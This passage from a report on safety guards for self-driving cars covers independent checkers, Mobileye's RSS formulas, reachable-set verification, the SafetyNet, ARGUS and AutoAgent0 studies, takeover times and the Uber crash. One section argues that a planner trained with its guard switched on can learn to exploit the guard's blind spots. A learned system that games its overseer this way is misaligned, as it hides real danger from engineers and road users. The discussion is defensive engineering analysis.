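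Some hazards involve no collision. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency crews. A guard that stops the car whenever there is doubt could make this problem worse.

The SafetyNet results weaken the claim that guards inevitably make a car brake harshly. Adding the fallback layer reduced uncomfortable braking by 92%, although it increased overly passive driving by 29.5%. A guard that accounts for the surrounding traffic and can choose among several safe paths needs to brake hard less often than one that only detects an obstruction. These objections therefore apply much more strongly to a crude guard used alone than to one kept in reserve behind better guards.

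*Certified Control* proposes another way to keep the checker simple. The main system has to supply evidence that each action is safe, and a small monitor verifies the evidence. To continue at 50 kilometres an hour, the main system might have to present laser reflections from the road surface all along its path. It could not do this in the example, because the woman would block some of them. The researchers tested the idea on obstacle detection and lane following, in simulation and with a small racecar, so it is far from proven in city traffic.

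### What companies say they build

Driverless-car companies publish much less about their guards than aircraft manufacturers have about flight computers. They often specify which components exist without making clear whether those components can fail together.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate, AI-based system that checks every trajectory the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo says it added the system because engineers cannot easily understand how a network makes decisions when it turns raw images directly into steering commands.

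Waymo calls its validation layer independent but does not say what perception it uses. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) suggests that the layer shares at least some information with the planner, because one component, the "World Decoder", produces both the trajectories and signals for validating them. If the layer had no other source of information, it would approve a path towards the woman missing from that information.

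Waymo says the car also has independent collision-avoidance systems that monitor the road ahead and behind, and can slow or stop the car if the main system does not respond. Such a system could save the woman, but Waymo does not say how it detects people or how often it fails. Waymo's *Look under our trunk* (2026) describes two computing units, either of which can take over from the other. The second unit protects against a broken computer, but it would also miss her if it ran the same perception software.

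Waymo reports that over more than 100 million miles, its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This is important evidence about the whole car, but it doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes.

The chipmaker NVIDIA supplies driving software that runs two systems in parallel. A learned "end-to-end" system, which turns sensor data into a driving path, does most of the driving, while a conventional system adds redundancy and safety limits. NVIDIA introduced the pair in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, and eeNews Europe's *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA launch autonomous S-Class* reports the same approach for a car intended as a robotaxi.

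Engineers can inspect the conventional system rule by rule. Whether it helps the woman depends on whether it has separate perception. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* says the company pairs its Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks", but does not explain what makes them independent.

Mobileye has published more of its reasoning. Its *True Redundancy* contrasts the company's design with cars that combine all their sensors into one world model. Mobileye's cameras build one complete model, and its radar and lidar build another.

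A *primary* system proposes a path, a *guardian* checks whether it is valid, and a *fallback* supplies another path if the guardian rejects the first. In Mobileye's example, the car must decide whether to brake, using cameras as the primary, radar as the guardian and lidar as the fallback. If the cameras miss a woman in the road but the radar and lidar both detect her, the guardian rejects the cameras' path and the car brakes based on the lidar. If the cameras and radar both miss her, the guardian approves the path and the car doesn't use the lidar.

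For yes-or-no decisions, Mobileye's scheme is the same as a majority vote. Mobileye designed it for decisions with more than two options, such as where the lane goes. Three systems might then give three different answers, leaving no majority.

Using three systems also addresses false alarms. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), an earlier Mobileye paper, distinguishes missed dangers from "ghosts" (dangers that do not exist). A car with two detectors that brakes when either raises an alarm has fewer misses but more ghosts than a car with a single detector, and waiting for both does the opposite. Braking when at least two of three detectors raise an alarm reduces both kinds of error.

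The paper gives a limit on how often the majority is wrong:

P(majority misses) ≤ 3*cp*²

Here *p* is the largest chance that any one system misses a danger, and *c* allows for misses that coincide more often than they would by chance. If the systems are independent, *c* is 1. Each system could then miss a danger about once in 55,000 hours, which is feasible to test, and the combined rate would stay below one miss in a billion hours. If *c* is 100, as for the two pedestrian detectors in the earlier calculation, each system has to miss dangers a tenth as often.

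Mobileye's later claims depend on a low value of *c*. In slides on the primary, guardian and fallback scheme, Mobileye states a theorem that the combined error shrinks with the square of the individual error if the three systems fail independently. In its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2025, Mobileye says that the system fails only if two subsystems fail together. This describes the logic well, but it does not tell investors how often that happens.

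Shared hardware could also cause the systems to fail together. In Chauffeur, Mobileye's planned product for private cars, one chip runs both the radar and lidar perception and the software that combines the systems' answers. Mobileye's annual report lists Chauffeur and the driverless version, Drive, as products the company still expected to deploy.

Mobileye (2026) reports that the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended the company's safety management system in March 2026 after a year-long review. The review covered policies, procedures and responsibilities, so it provides some evidence about Mobileye's processes but does not measure how often cameras and radar miss the same person.

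Tesla and the British company Wayve rely more heavily on one learned model. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued in October 2025 that engineers cannot write rules for all the small value judgements in driving, such as whether to enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. He also argued that separating perception from planning can discard information the planner needs. Wayve says that a single model can adapt to new cities and vehicles without detailed maps or new hand-written rules.

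These reasons partly hold in the example. A conventional perception system may drop a faint shape because it is too uncertain to list as an object, whereas an end-to-end network can slow down in response to the same shape. But if the network does not respond, a guard may have no list of objects to check. A developer can add separate emergency braking to an end-to-end car, but neither company has published enough about its onboard checks to show how independent they are.

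Mobileye, a competitor, objects that a network trained on human driving can learn common bad habits, such as rolling through stop signs, and may still handle rare situations poorly. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) argues for separate components with overlapping methods instead. GM's *Compound AI* (2026) also favours a design between separate modules and a single end-to-end model.

### What the safety standards ask for

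Four standards bear on how independent a car's guards need to be, and none requires a particular arrangement.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a car's electronics and software. It grades safety requirements from ASIL A, the least strict, to ASIL D, the strictest. Engineers may split a strict requirement between two components, which the standard calls *decomposition*. For a level D requirement, for example, they can develop both components to level B, or one to level D and the other under ordinary quality management. Each component must be able to meet the safety requirement by itself, and the engineers must look for failures with a common cause and failures that spread from one component to the other.

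A developer could use decomposition to assign level D to a carefully engineered guard and make no safety claim for the learned planner. But if both use the same world model, an error in it defeats both, so the perception software that builds the model has to meet the full level D requirement that the developer hoped to avoid.

ISO 26262 also doesn't cover much of what happens in the example, because the cameras, chips and code may all be working as designed when the network misses the woman. ISO 21448 covers these cases, which it calls *functional insufficiencies*. It requires developers to identify the conditions that trigger them (such as dark clothes on a wet road), reduce the risk, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. It has no equivalent of decomposition, so it doesn't let a developer relax the requirements on one network by adding another.

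UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. A developer who relies on two layers being independent has to justify that claim, including by addressing causes that could make both layers fail. The standard also calls for developers to keep checking the argument against experience on the road.

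ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components in road vehicles. It covers training data selection, testing, and design measures such as monitors and diverse models. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue before experts have agreed on a full standard.

None of the four sets a numerical limit on how often two neural networks may fail together. A developer might train the planner's and the guard's perception networks separately but label both sets of images with the same automatic tool. If that tool regularly fails to label people in dark clothes, both networks can learn to miss them.

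## Checking a planned path before the car follows it

An action guard may have to check ten proposed paths a second, and each check needs an assumption about what other road users will do next. Dangerous paths get through if the assumption is too optimistic, and the car keeps braking for dangers that don't occur if it is too pessimistic.

### The check, step by step

Suppose a car is driving at 50 kilometres an hour towards a delivery van that blocks its lane. The planner generates a path that crosses the centre line for four seconds to pass the van. An oncoming car is 120 metres away, travelling at the same speed.

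1. The guard receives the path and tests whether the car can physically follow it. A path that needs impossibly sharp steering fails here.
2. The guard predicts what the others could do. If the oncoming car holds its speed, it will cover 56 metres in four seconds.
3. The guard compares the path with these predictions and with the traffic rules. At constant speeds, the cars will still be 9 metres apart when the planner's car returns to its lane. If the oncoming car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it covers another 16 metres and they collide.
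4. The guard confirms that the car can still stop safely if the plan goes wrong. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes about 16 metres, so until the car is that close to the van it can still stop behind it.
5. The guard accepts the path, alters it (for example, by slowing down to let the oncoming car through first) or replaces it with a stop.

In the fourth step, described in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), the planning software has to supply both an intended path and a fail-safe path. The intended path has to be drivable and legal, but only the fail-safe path has to stay clear of everywhere that other road users could go in the worst case. If the whole manoeuvre had to be proven safe against every possible reaction, the car could rarely pass anything. With two paths, it can approach the van on an optimistic forecast as long as it can still stop behind the van. After that it needs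 stronger evidence, in line with the last-recoverable-moment rule for aircraft.

### A formula for the gap to the car in front

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's set of rules, replaces open-ended prediction with a few fixed limits on how others behave. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* points out that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot escape if another car swerves into it. RSS is therefore designed to keep a car from ever causing a crash and to let it compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes.

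Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns five common-sense driving rules into mathematics. A driver should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or take a right of way that others have not given. A driver should also be careful where visibility is limited, and prevent a crash whenever possible without causing another.

For the first rule, the smallest safe gap to the car in front is:

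*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*c*)

- *d* is the distance between the bumpers (or zero, if the formula gives a negative number).
- *v* is the speed of the car behind, and *u* is the speed of the car in front.
- *ρ* is the response time of the car behind.
- *a* is the most that the car behind might accelerate during that time.
- *b* is the least braking that the car behind will then apply.
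- *c* is the hardest braking to expect from the car in front.

The first three terms add up to the worst-case stopping distance of the car behind. The last term subtracts the distance the car in front covers while it stops.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour). The car behind takes 0.5 seconds to respond, might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared in the meantime, and then brakes at 4. The car in front brakes at 8. During the response time, the car behind covers 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 metres per second. It needs another 55 metres to stop, while the car in front stops in 25. The safe gap is therefore about 40 metres. If the car behind can brake at 6 instead of 4, it stops in 37 metres, and the safe gap falls to 22 metres.

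If the gap becomes shorter than *d*, the car behind must start braking at *b* or harder within its response time, and continue until the gap is safe again. This provably prevents rear-end collisions, because the gap must become unsafe before a collision can happen, and when it first becomes unsafe it is still just long enough for the required response. The car therefore either restores a safe gap or stops in time, and the same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe.

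Almost every alarm from this rule is false, in the sense that the car in front does not go on to brake as hard as it can. The number of alarms depends heavily on the assumed braking. Suppose a planner trained on human driving keeps an average gap of 32 metres at this speed, with a standard deviation of 6 metres. The table shows the gap that RSS would require and, in brackets, how much of the time the planner's gap would be too short:

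| Assumed braking of the car behind | Car in front brakes at 8 m/s² | Car in front brakes at 10 m/s² | Car in front stops instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 40 m (92%) | 45 m (99%) | 65 m (nearly 100%) |
| 6 m/s² | 22 m (5%) | 27 m (20%) | 47 m (99%) |

When the car's assumed braking rate is raised from 4 to 6 m/s², the guard rejects planned paths 5% of the time instead of almost constantly. But the shorter gap this allows is safe only if the car really can brake that hard. If worn tyres limit it to 4 m/s² and the vehicle 22 metres ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the car can hit that vehicle at about 44 kilometres an hour.

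Mobileye's paper acknowledges this trade-off, noting that treating every car in front as stationary would prevent a normal flow of traffic. It argues that regulators should choose the values, because the values define what a driver may assume about everyone else. They could vary with the weather, and a robotic car could have a shorter response time than a person.

When two cars meet head-on, their stopping distances add instead of partly cancelling. If both are travelling at 20 metres per second, with the same response time and acceleration, and the car on the wrong side of the road brakes at 6 metres per second squared while the other brakes at 4, the safe distance is about 112 metres. RSS applies such rules to each nearby road user separately and uses the strictest limit, which keeps the calculation small enough to repeat many times a second.

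### Calculating everywhere another car could be

*Reachable-set verification* calculates every place that each other road user could occupy at each moment over the next few seconds, and requires the self-driving car to stay out of all of them. If another car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared and accelerate at up to 2, it could be anywhere from 16 to 21 metres further along the road after one second. The range is 24 to 44 metres after two seconds and 25 to 69 after three. Possible lane changes widen the region.

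Althoff and Dolan demonstrated the approach in test drives with an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University (*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, 2014). Their calculation also allowed for sensor noise and other disturbances. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff explain that the car should do this work while driving because every traffic situation is different, and developers could not practically verify them all in advance.

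In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) consider only what other road users could do within the traffic rules. If the calculation included everything physically possible, an oncoming car could always swerve across the road, and often no path would be safe. They call the resulting standard *legal safety*, which means that the car never causes an accident, however others lawfully behave.

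*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes how the method also keeps a verified stop ready at all times. The path the car is following already ends in a manoeuvre that the software has verified, such as braking to a halt in its lane. If the car replans every half second, for example, the software has that long to find a new path that also has a verified ending. If the planner's proposal fails the check, the software shifts it gradually towards the fail-safe manoeuvre and checks again. If no path passes in time, or the calculation fails, the car carries out the manoeuvre already verified and stops.

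RSS also relies on the car being able to brake in time, but its following-distance formula applies to one pair of cars in one lane. Reachable sets can cover several road users and an awkward road layout together. However, the sets grow with time, so checking far ahead leaves little free road.

Pek and colleagues tested the method in simulations based on everyday traffic, according to an announcement from the Technical University of Munich, where they worked (TUM, 2020). Althoff said that it prevented accidents, brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies and did not make the driving worse. This is the developers' own summary, and it does not show how often the method would interrupt a planner that drives more assertively.

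The method does not depend on how the planner works. *SanDRA* (2025) applies it to a large language model that makes driving decisions. SanDRA rules out illegal options using the most likely movements of other vehicles, and rules out unsafe options using reachable sets. It calculates a fail-safe path in parallel.

### SafetyNet in San Francisco

*SafetyNet*, by Vitelli and colleagues at a Toyota subsidiary, was an early test of a rule-based guard around a learned planner. The planner was trained on 300 hours of human driving. The guard checks each path against the car's physical limits, the traffic rules and one predicted movement for each road user. If the path fails, the guard generates alternatives that keep a steady speed, keep a distance or make an emergency stop. It discards the unsafe ones and picks the one closest to the planner's original path.

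In simulations based on 80 hours of recorded traffic that the planner had not trained on, the collision rate fell by 95%, from 91.5 per 1,000 miles to 4.6, or one every 217 miles. The researchers counted a collision whenever the car came within 5 centimetres of anything.

The researchers did not count unnecessary interventions. The closest measure is the 29.5% rise in passive driving, which they recorded whenever the car fell well behind the human driver's progress. Some of that delay was needed to avoid real collisions, so the rise gives only a rough idea of how often the guard was too cautious.

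They then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The guard was in control about 7.9% of the time. This shows the system could work in real traffic, but the drive was too short to confirm the simulated collision rate. At one collision every 217 miles, a car has about an even chance of driving 150 miles without one.

The simulation can miss rear-end crashes caused by a guard braking abruptly. The other vehicles followed their recorded routes but could slow down to avoid a collision, so the simulated car behind would react better than some human drivers. Mobileye's paper makes the broader point that a simulator that is accurate for one planner can be wrong for another, because the new planner may do something odd that confuses real drivers in ways the simulator does not model. The same doubt applies to a guard, because it changes how the car drives.

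The rejected paths also revealed faults in the planner. It cut corners too closely, and it treated large vehicles as if they were the size of cars, so it nearly clipped a bus. It sometimes failed to give way near traffic lights, which the researchers traced to artificial disturbances they had added to the training data.

### Taking over from an end-to-end planner

SafetyNet's guard could use the list of objects that its planner received. An end-to-end planner may not supply such a list, so *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate network to build an overhead map from the car's cameras. Its guard therefore does not share the planner's world model, though both depend on the same cameras.

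ARGUS predicts three seconds ahead, assuming that vehicles keep their current steering and acceleration and that pedestrians walk straight. To allow for errors, it draws a box around each vehicle that grows to twice the vehicle's size over that time. If four of the last five checks predict a collision, a simple rule-based driver takes over, steers around obstacles and sets a safe speed. The planner gets control back after 20 clear checks in a row.

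The researchers tested ARGUS with three planners in the CARLA driving simulator, on 220 short routes full of hazards. ARGUS cut collisions by about half, from between 8.2 and 10.7 per kilometre to between 4.3 and 5.2. On 20 longer routes, collisions fell by about two-thirds, but none of the planners completed a route without a violation, with or without ARGUS.

Across all the routes, 64% of takeovers were necessary, meaning they came within three seconds before a violation such as a collision or a missed stop sign. The other 36% were false. Only 6% of violations came without a takeover, yet half the collisions remained on the short routes, so failing to detect danger does not seem to have been the main problem. Perfect information from the simulator also helped only a little, cutting collisions to about 4 per kilometre. The guard probably often took over too late, or its simple driver could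 not get the car out of trouble.

On ten of the routes, the researchers varied the number of warnings needed for a takeover, using one of the planners:

| Warnings needed | Takeovers that were unnecessary | Violations without a takeover | Routes completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| 2 of 3 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| 4 of 5 | 33% | 0% | 60% |
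| 5 of 5 | 43% | 33% | 20% |
| 8 of 10 | 40% | 50% | 20% |

Acting on a single warning catches every violation, but most of the resulting takeovers are unnecessary and can spoil a route that the planner would have completed. Waiting for five warnings out of five misses a third of the violations. Larger safety boxes also cause unnecessary takeovers. When the researchers let the boxes around other vehicles grow to three times the vehicle's size, 57% of takeovers were unnecessary and only 20% of routes succeeded. Ten routes contain few violations, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but they show how narrow the useful range of settings can be. The researchers also tuned the settings on examples from the same benchmark, and a different city might need different settings.

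### Finding a way out after the guard says no

A car that has stopped for a good reason may still need to get moving again, so *AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a search for alternative manoeuvres. A separate detection system examines the scene, and a rule-based checker scores each path the planner proposes. If no path passes, a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, chooses from a small library of manoeuvres such as braking, creeping forward, steering around an obstacle or reversing. Conventional software turns the choice into exact paths, and the same checker must approve one before the car can follow it. If the checker rejects them all, the model receives the reasons and can try again, up to three attempts in total, after which the car brakes.

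The researchers tested the parts in CARLA by adding them one at a time to an unchanged planner. The routes included rare hazards, such as animals crossing the road and a wall painted to look like the road ahead.

| Set-up | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With path checking | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With path checking and better detection | 0.050 | 74.0% |
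| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 0.145 | 83.4% |
| The same, with perfect knowledge of the scene | 0.110 | 90.3% |

Path checking alone prevented 79% of collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded because the car could only brake when its planned path failed the check. Better detection improved both figures. Adding recovery manoeuvres then raised the success rate again but nearly tripled the collisions, because driving around an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it. A taxi company might accept that trade-off to keep its cars from blocking streets, but it would need to look at the collision figures as well as the success rate to see it.

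The AutoAgent0 paper does not report how many interventions were unnecessary. The full system started a recovery about 20 times per kilometre. That rate would be intolerable in ordinary traffic, though it is less surprising on routes designed to cause trouble.

The language model is also slow. Anthropic's Opus 5, which the researchers used in most tests, typically took 4.7 seconds to answer, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 65 metres in that time. The model can help a car that has stopped or is moving very slowly, but the checker and the brakes have to handle the emergency itself.

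### Comparing the path with the stated reasons

Some recent planners write a short explanation, such as "slow down for the red traffic light", before they propose a path. A guard can check whether the path matches the explanation. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested this in *Drive the Thoughts* on 150 explanations and paths from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, recorded in a simulator that reconstructs real streets.

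The explanations were often a poor standard for checking the path. Human reviewers judged 50 of the 150 unreliable, mostly for describing something that was not there. In one case the model planned to keep its distance from a vehicle "directly ahead" that was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the path.

Mismatched paths were unsafe more often than matching ones (7 of 26, compared with 2 of 74). The researchers then had language models look for mismatches. The best set-up, which used Claude Opus 5.5, flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths and raised false alarms on 18 of the 91 safe ones. A simple rule that raised an alarm if the car could reach another road user within two seconds caught 4 of the 9 unsafe paths, with 33 false alarms.

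The language models needed information about the shape of the road. For example, the planner wrote that it would "nudge left" around a rubbish bin on a road that curved right. The path ended more than 6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, which seemed to contradict the plan, but the car had moved left relative to the centre of the lane. Adding lane positions cut Opus 5.5's mistaken reports of a mismatch from 15 to 4.

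Yu and colleagues checked recorded paths and did not let the alarms affect the driving, so their experiment did not measure how many collisions the alarms would prevent. It also used only the explanations that people had already found reliable, which left out 8 of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set. A false alarm on one safe path in five would be far too many for a planner that proposes ten paths a second, although ordinary driving might produce fewer than the varied scenes the researchers chose.

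The check has a more basic limit, because the explanation and the path come from the same network. If that network misses a pedestrian, it may output both an explanation that the lane is clear and a path that keeps the same speed. These match, so the check will not catch the error.

### Wrong predictions and late warnings

Every guard described here can fail when another road user does something that its predictions exclude. In one of SafetyNet's simulated failures, the planner had taken the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The guard had no rule about staying away from the line, and its single prediction did not allow for the change, so the fallback path passed uncomfortably close to the other vehicle. The RSS proof no longer holds if the car in front slows down faster than *c*, for example because it hits a stationary lorry, and legal safety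 does not cover a driver who runs a red light.

Reachable sets protect against surprises better than a single prediction does, because they include unlikely movements as well as likely ones. But a method that included every illegal movement would leave the car nowhere to go. Developers have to decide which illegal movements are common enough to account for, and records of real traffic are a better basis for that decision than the traffic code.

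A correct warning can also come too late. ARGUS takes about 0.37 seconds per check, mostly to build its map. Waiting for four checks in a row would take about 1.5 seconds, in which a real car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel about 20 metres. Faster computers would shorten the delay, but any rule that requires repeated warnings delays the response to reduce false alarms, as flight computers do when they compare sensors. In a test by AutoAgent0's researchers, the car hit a pedestrian because a different guard, which reacted when the planner seemed uncertain, needed three warnings in a row and did not get them.

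Yu and colleagues measured the same trade-off with a smaller language model. Requiring two warnings in a row instead of one raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

### Cars that stop and stay stopped

A guard that can only brake tends to leave the car stuck. The AutoAgent0 paper compares its system with several simpler guards, using the same planner on 160 routes. RSS braking lowered the share of successful routes from 63.8% to 55.6%, and a guard that reacted to uncertainty lowered it to 46.3%. AutoAgent0 raised it to 83.8%.

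The comparison is a poor test of RSS as a guard because the researchers let RSS braking replace the planner's path only when braking also scored higher. In one run, RSS called for braking as animals crossed the road, but the planner's path scored higher and the car hit them. If RSS could always override the planner, it might have prevented that collision, but it might also have left the car stuck more often.

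A car can also drive safely and still fail to reach its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* tested this in a simple motorway simulator by inserting faulty commands, such as an instruction to skip a required stop or enter a closed area. A guard that checked only for immediate dangers such as collisions left the success rate at 44%, the same as with no guard. A guard that also predicted whether the car could still complete its trip raised the rate to 73% over 108 runs and used its fallback about five times per run. An adapted collision-avoidance program intervened about 50 times per run and succeeded in 40% of runs. A driverless taxi might similarly check that its planned path does not enter a street that firefighters have closed.

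### A planner that leans on its guard

SafetyNet reports that collisions stayed close to zero with the guard switched on, even when the planner had trained on less than 50 hours of driving and was unstable by itself. The paper presents this as an advantage because a team can start road tests earlier. It also means that the collision rate of the whole car is a poor measure of the planner. If a new version of the planner is much worse, the guard may hide the change until the car meets a situation the guard cannot handle.

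Training a planner with the guard switched on can lead it to propose dangerous paths more often. Suppose a developer trains the planner in simulation and rewards it for quick progress without collisions. When the planner proposes a dangerous path, the guard corrects it, so the planner loses little or no reward and training does little to discourage such paths. Suppose also that the guard misses one dangerous path in 1,000. If the planner originally proposed one every 100 hours, the car would crash once every 100,000 hours. If the planner comes to propose one every hour, the car will crash once every 1,000 hours.

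The guard's own miss rate would probably rise too. Training favours whatever earns a reward, including fast but dangerous paths that the guard fails to block. With a guard like SafetyNet's, which had no rule about keeping away from the dividing line, a planner could learn to drive along it. The planner's mistakes would then cluster where the guard is weak, so the two layers would no longer be independent.

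The argument for this risk rests on how training works, not on measurements. The planners in SafetyNet and ARGUS learned from recorded driving without a guard, and AutoAgent0 left its planners unchanged. A developer can reduce the risk by training with the guard switched off, or by penalising every intervention by the guard as heavily as a collision. Heavy penalties can make the planner overly cautious, and it still won't learn from them about dangers that the guard does not detect. It therefore helps to keep at least one check out of training and to record how often that check rejects paths from each new version of the planner.

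## Giving people a role in supervising self-driving cars

Most cars that can steer themselves still rely on a driver to catch what the automatic guards miss. Test cars usually carry paid staff, and driverless taxis can request help from someone in an office. The table compares these four jobs with that of the pilot monitoring in an airliner:

| Role | What the person sees | Time to act | Authority | Cost of a missed intervention |
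|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver supervising assistance | The road and the dashboard | A few seconds, often with no warning | Full control | Often a crash at full speed |
| Driver who may look away | A book or a screen, until the car requests a takeover | About ten seconds | Full control after taking over | The car stops by itself, perhaps in a traffic lane |
| Paid safety driver in a test car | The road and a tablet | A few seconds, often with no warning | Full control | A crash caused by unfinished software |
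| Remote helper | Images from the car's cameras, slightly delayed | Seconds or minutes, usually with the car stopped | Answers questions and suggests paths | Usually a stuck car, but a wrong answer can be dangerous |
| Pilot monitoring | Separate instruments and the view outside | Often minutes | Can challenge the other pilot and take over | Usually another chance to catch the error |

### How long a takeover takes

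On a motorway, a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour) covers 150 metres during a five-second takeover. If the driver then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs another 75 metres to stop. The system therefore has to alert the driver at least 225 metres before a stationary lorry. The long-range radar on Uber's 2018 test cars reached 180 metres at most, which would have left a driver 3.5 seconds to take over.

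Many drivers need more than five seconds to take over from an automated car. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to take over when nothing was wrong. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for drivers who were reading. The slowest response took about 26 seconds, in which a car at 30 metres per second would travel almost 800 metres.

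Zhang and colleagues (2019) reviewed 129 studies and found that drivers took back control in about 2.7 seconds on average, and faster in urgent situations. But a driver who has taken the wheel may still steer badly. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Drivers on a dull commute may be slower, because people in simulators expect something to happen.

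A car whose driver may look away therefore has to handle sudden hazards by itself. It can rely on the driver to take over only for events it can predict well in advance, such as the end of the motorway.

### Hands off, eyes on

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some motorways, but they must keep watching the road. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation* reports that the San Antonio driver was looking at the car's display just before the car crashed at 74 miles an hour (119 kilometres an hour). The Philadelphia driver was drunk and looking at a phone.

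The NTSB, which investigates road crashes as well as air accidents, found that the driver monitoring in Ford's BlueCruise did not deal effectively with distraction, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. Drivers could also switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise, which removed a layer of protection when they were likely to be paying less attention.

The two BlueCruise crashes show that a camera pointed at the driver is not enough to keep the driver's eyes on the road. Two crashes cannot show whether BlueCruise is more dangerous than ordinary driving, and a drunk driver might have crashed without it.

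### The Uber crash

Uber's test car had a paid safety driver when it killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence, in seconds before impact:

- **5.6** Radar detects her about 107 metres ahead. The software classifies her as a vehicle.
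- **5.2** Lidar detects her, and the software changes the label to "other" and treats her as stationary.
- **4.2 to 2.7** The label alternates between "vehicle" and "other".
- **2.6** The label changes to "bicycle". The software soon predicts that she will continue along the next lane.
- **1.5** The label returns to "other". She is now partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to pass on her right, the side she is walking towards.
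- **1.2** The label changes to "bicycle" again. The car can no longer steer around her, and the software holds back emergency braking for one second.
- **0.2** The second ends. An alarm sounds, and the software starts a gentle slowdown.
- **0.02** The safety driver turns the wheel.

The car hit her at 39 miles an hour (63 kilometres an hour).

Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It was also not designed to allow for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crossing, although Uber's safety drivers often saw people do so.

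Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The safety driver was supposed to deal with real emergencies during that second, but no alarm sounded when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision completely. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. By a rough calculation, braking at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact could have cut the car's speed to about 37 kilometres an hour. (This assumes the faster build-up of braking that Uber allowed after the crash.)

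Several other safeguards existed mainly on paper:

| Layer | What it was supposed to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's automatic braking | Detect pedestrians and brake | Switched off whenever Uber's software was driving |
| Safety driver | Watch the road, with hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake | Looked down for five of the last six seconds |
| Second operator | Record events and provide another pair of eyes | Uber had removed this role about five months earlier |
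| Camera facing the safety driver | Let managers check for phone use | Managers rarely looked at the videos |
| Safety management | Assess the risks of testing | No safety division or formal safety plan |

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a British track test a real Volvo also avoided a dummy or greatly reduced the impact speed. Uber had switched the system off because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Within nine months of the crash, Uber and Volvo had solved both problems.

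The safety driver had a television show streaming on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for poor supervision and for failing to plan for *automation complacency*, people's tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. About 23 minutes before the crash, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident.

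The operator deliberately broke the rules by streaming a show, so complacency does not excuse it. But the breach was also predictable, because Uber had caught 18 operators using phones in less than a year, even though managers usually checked the videos only after someone reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked her videos, and she had recently received a performance award.

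Uber went from two operators per car to one so that it could run more cars, and gave the remaining operator the second one's job of recording events on a tablet. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two operators. A second person might have objected to the phone but might still have missed the pedestrian. Uber's second operators had a laptop to work on, and in Skitka's experiments a partner with other work to do caught no extra errors. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and told the one in the passenger seat to watch the road too.

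### The Cruise collision

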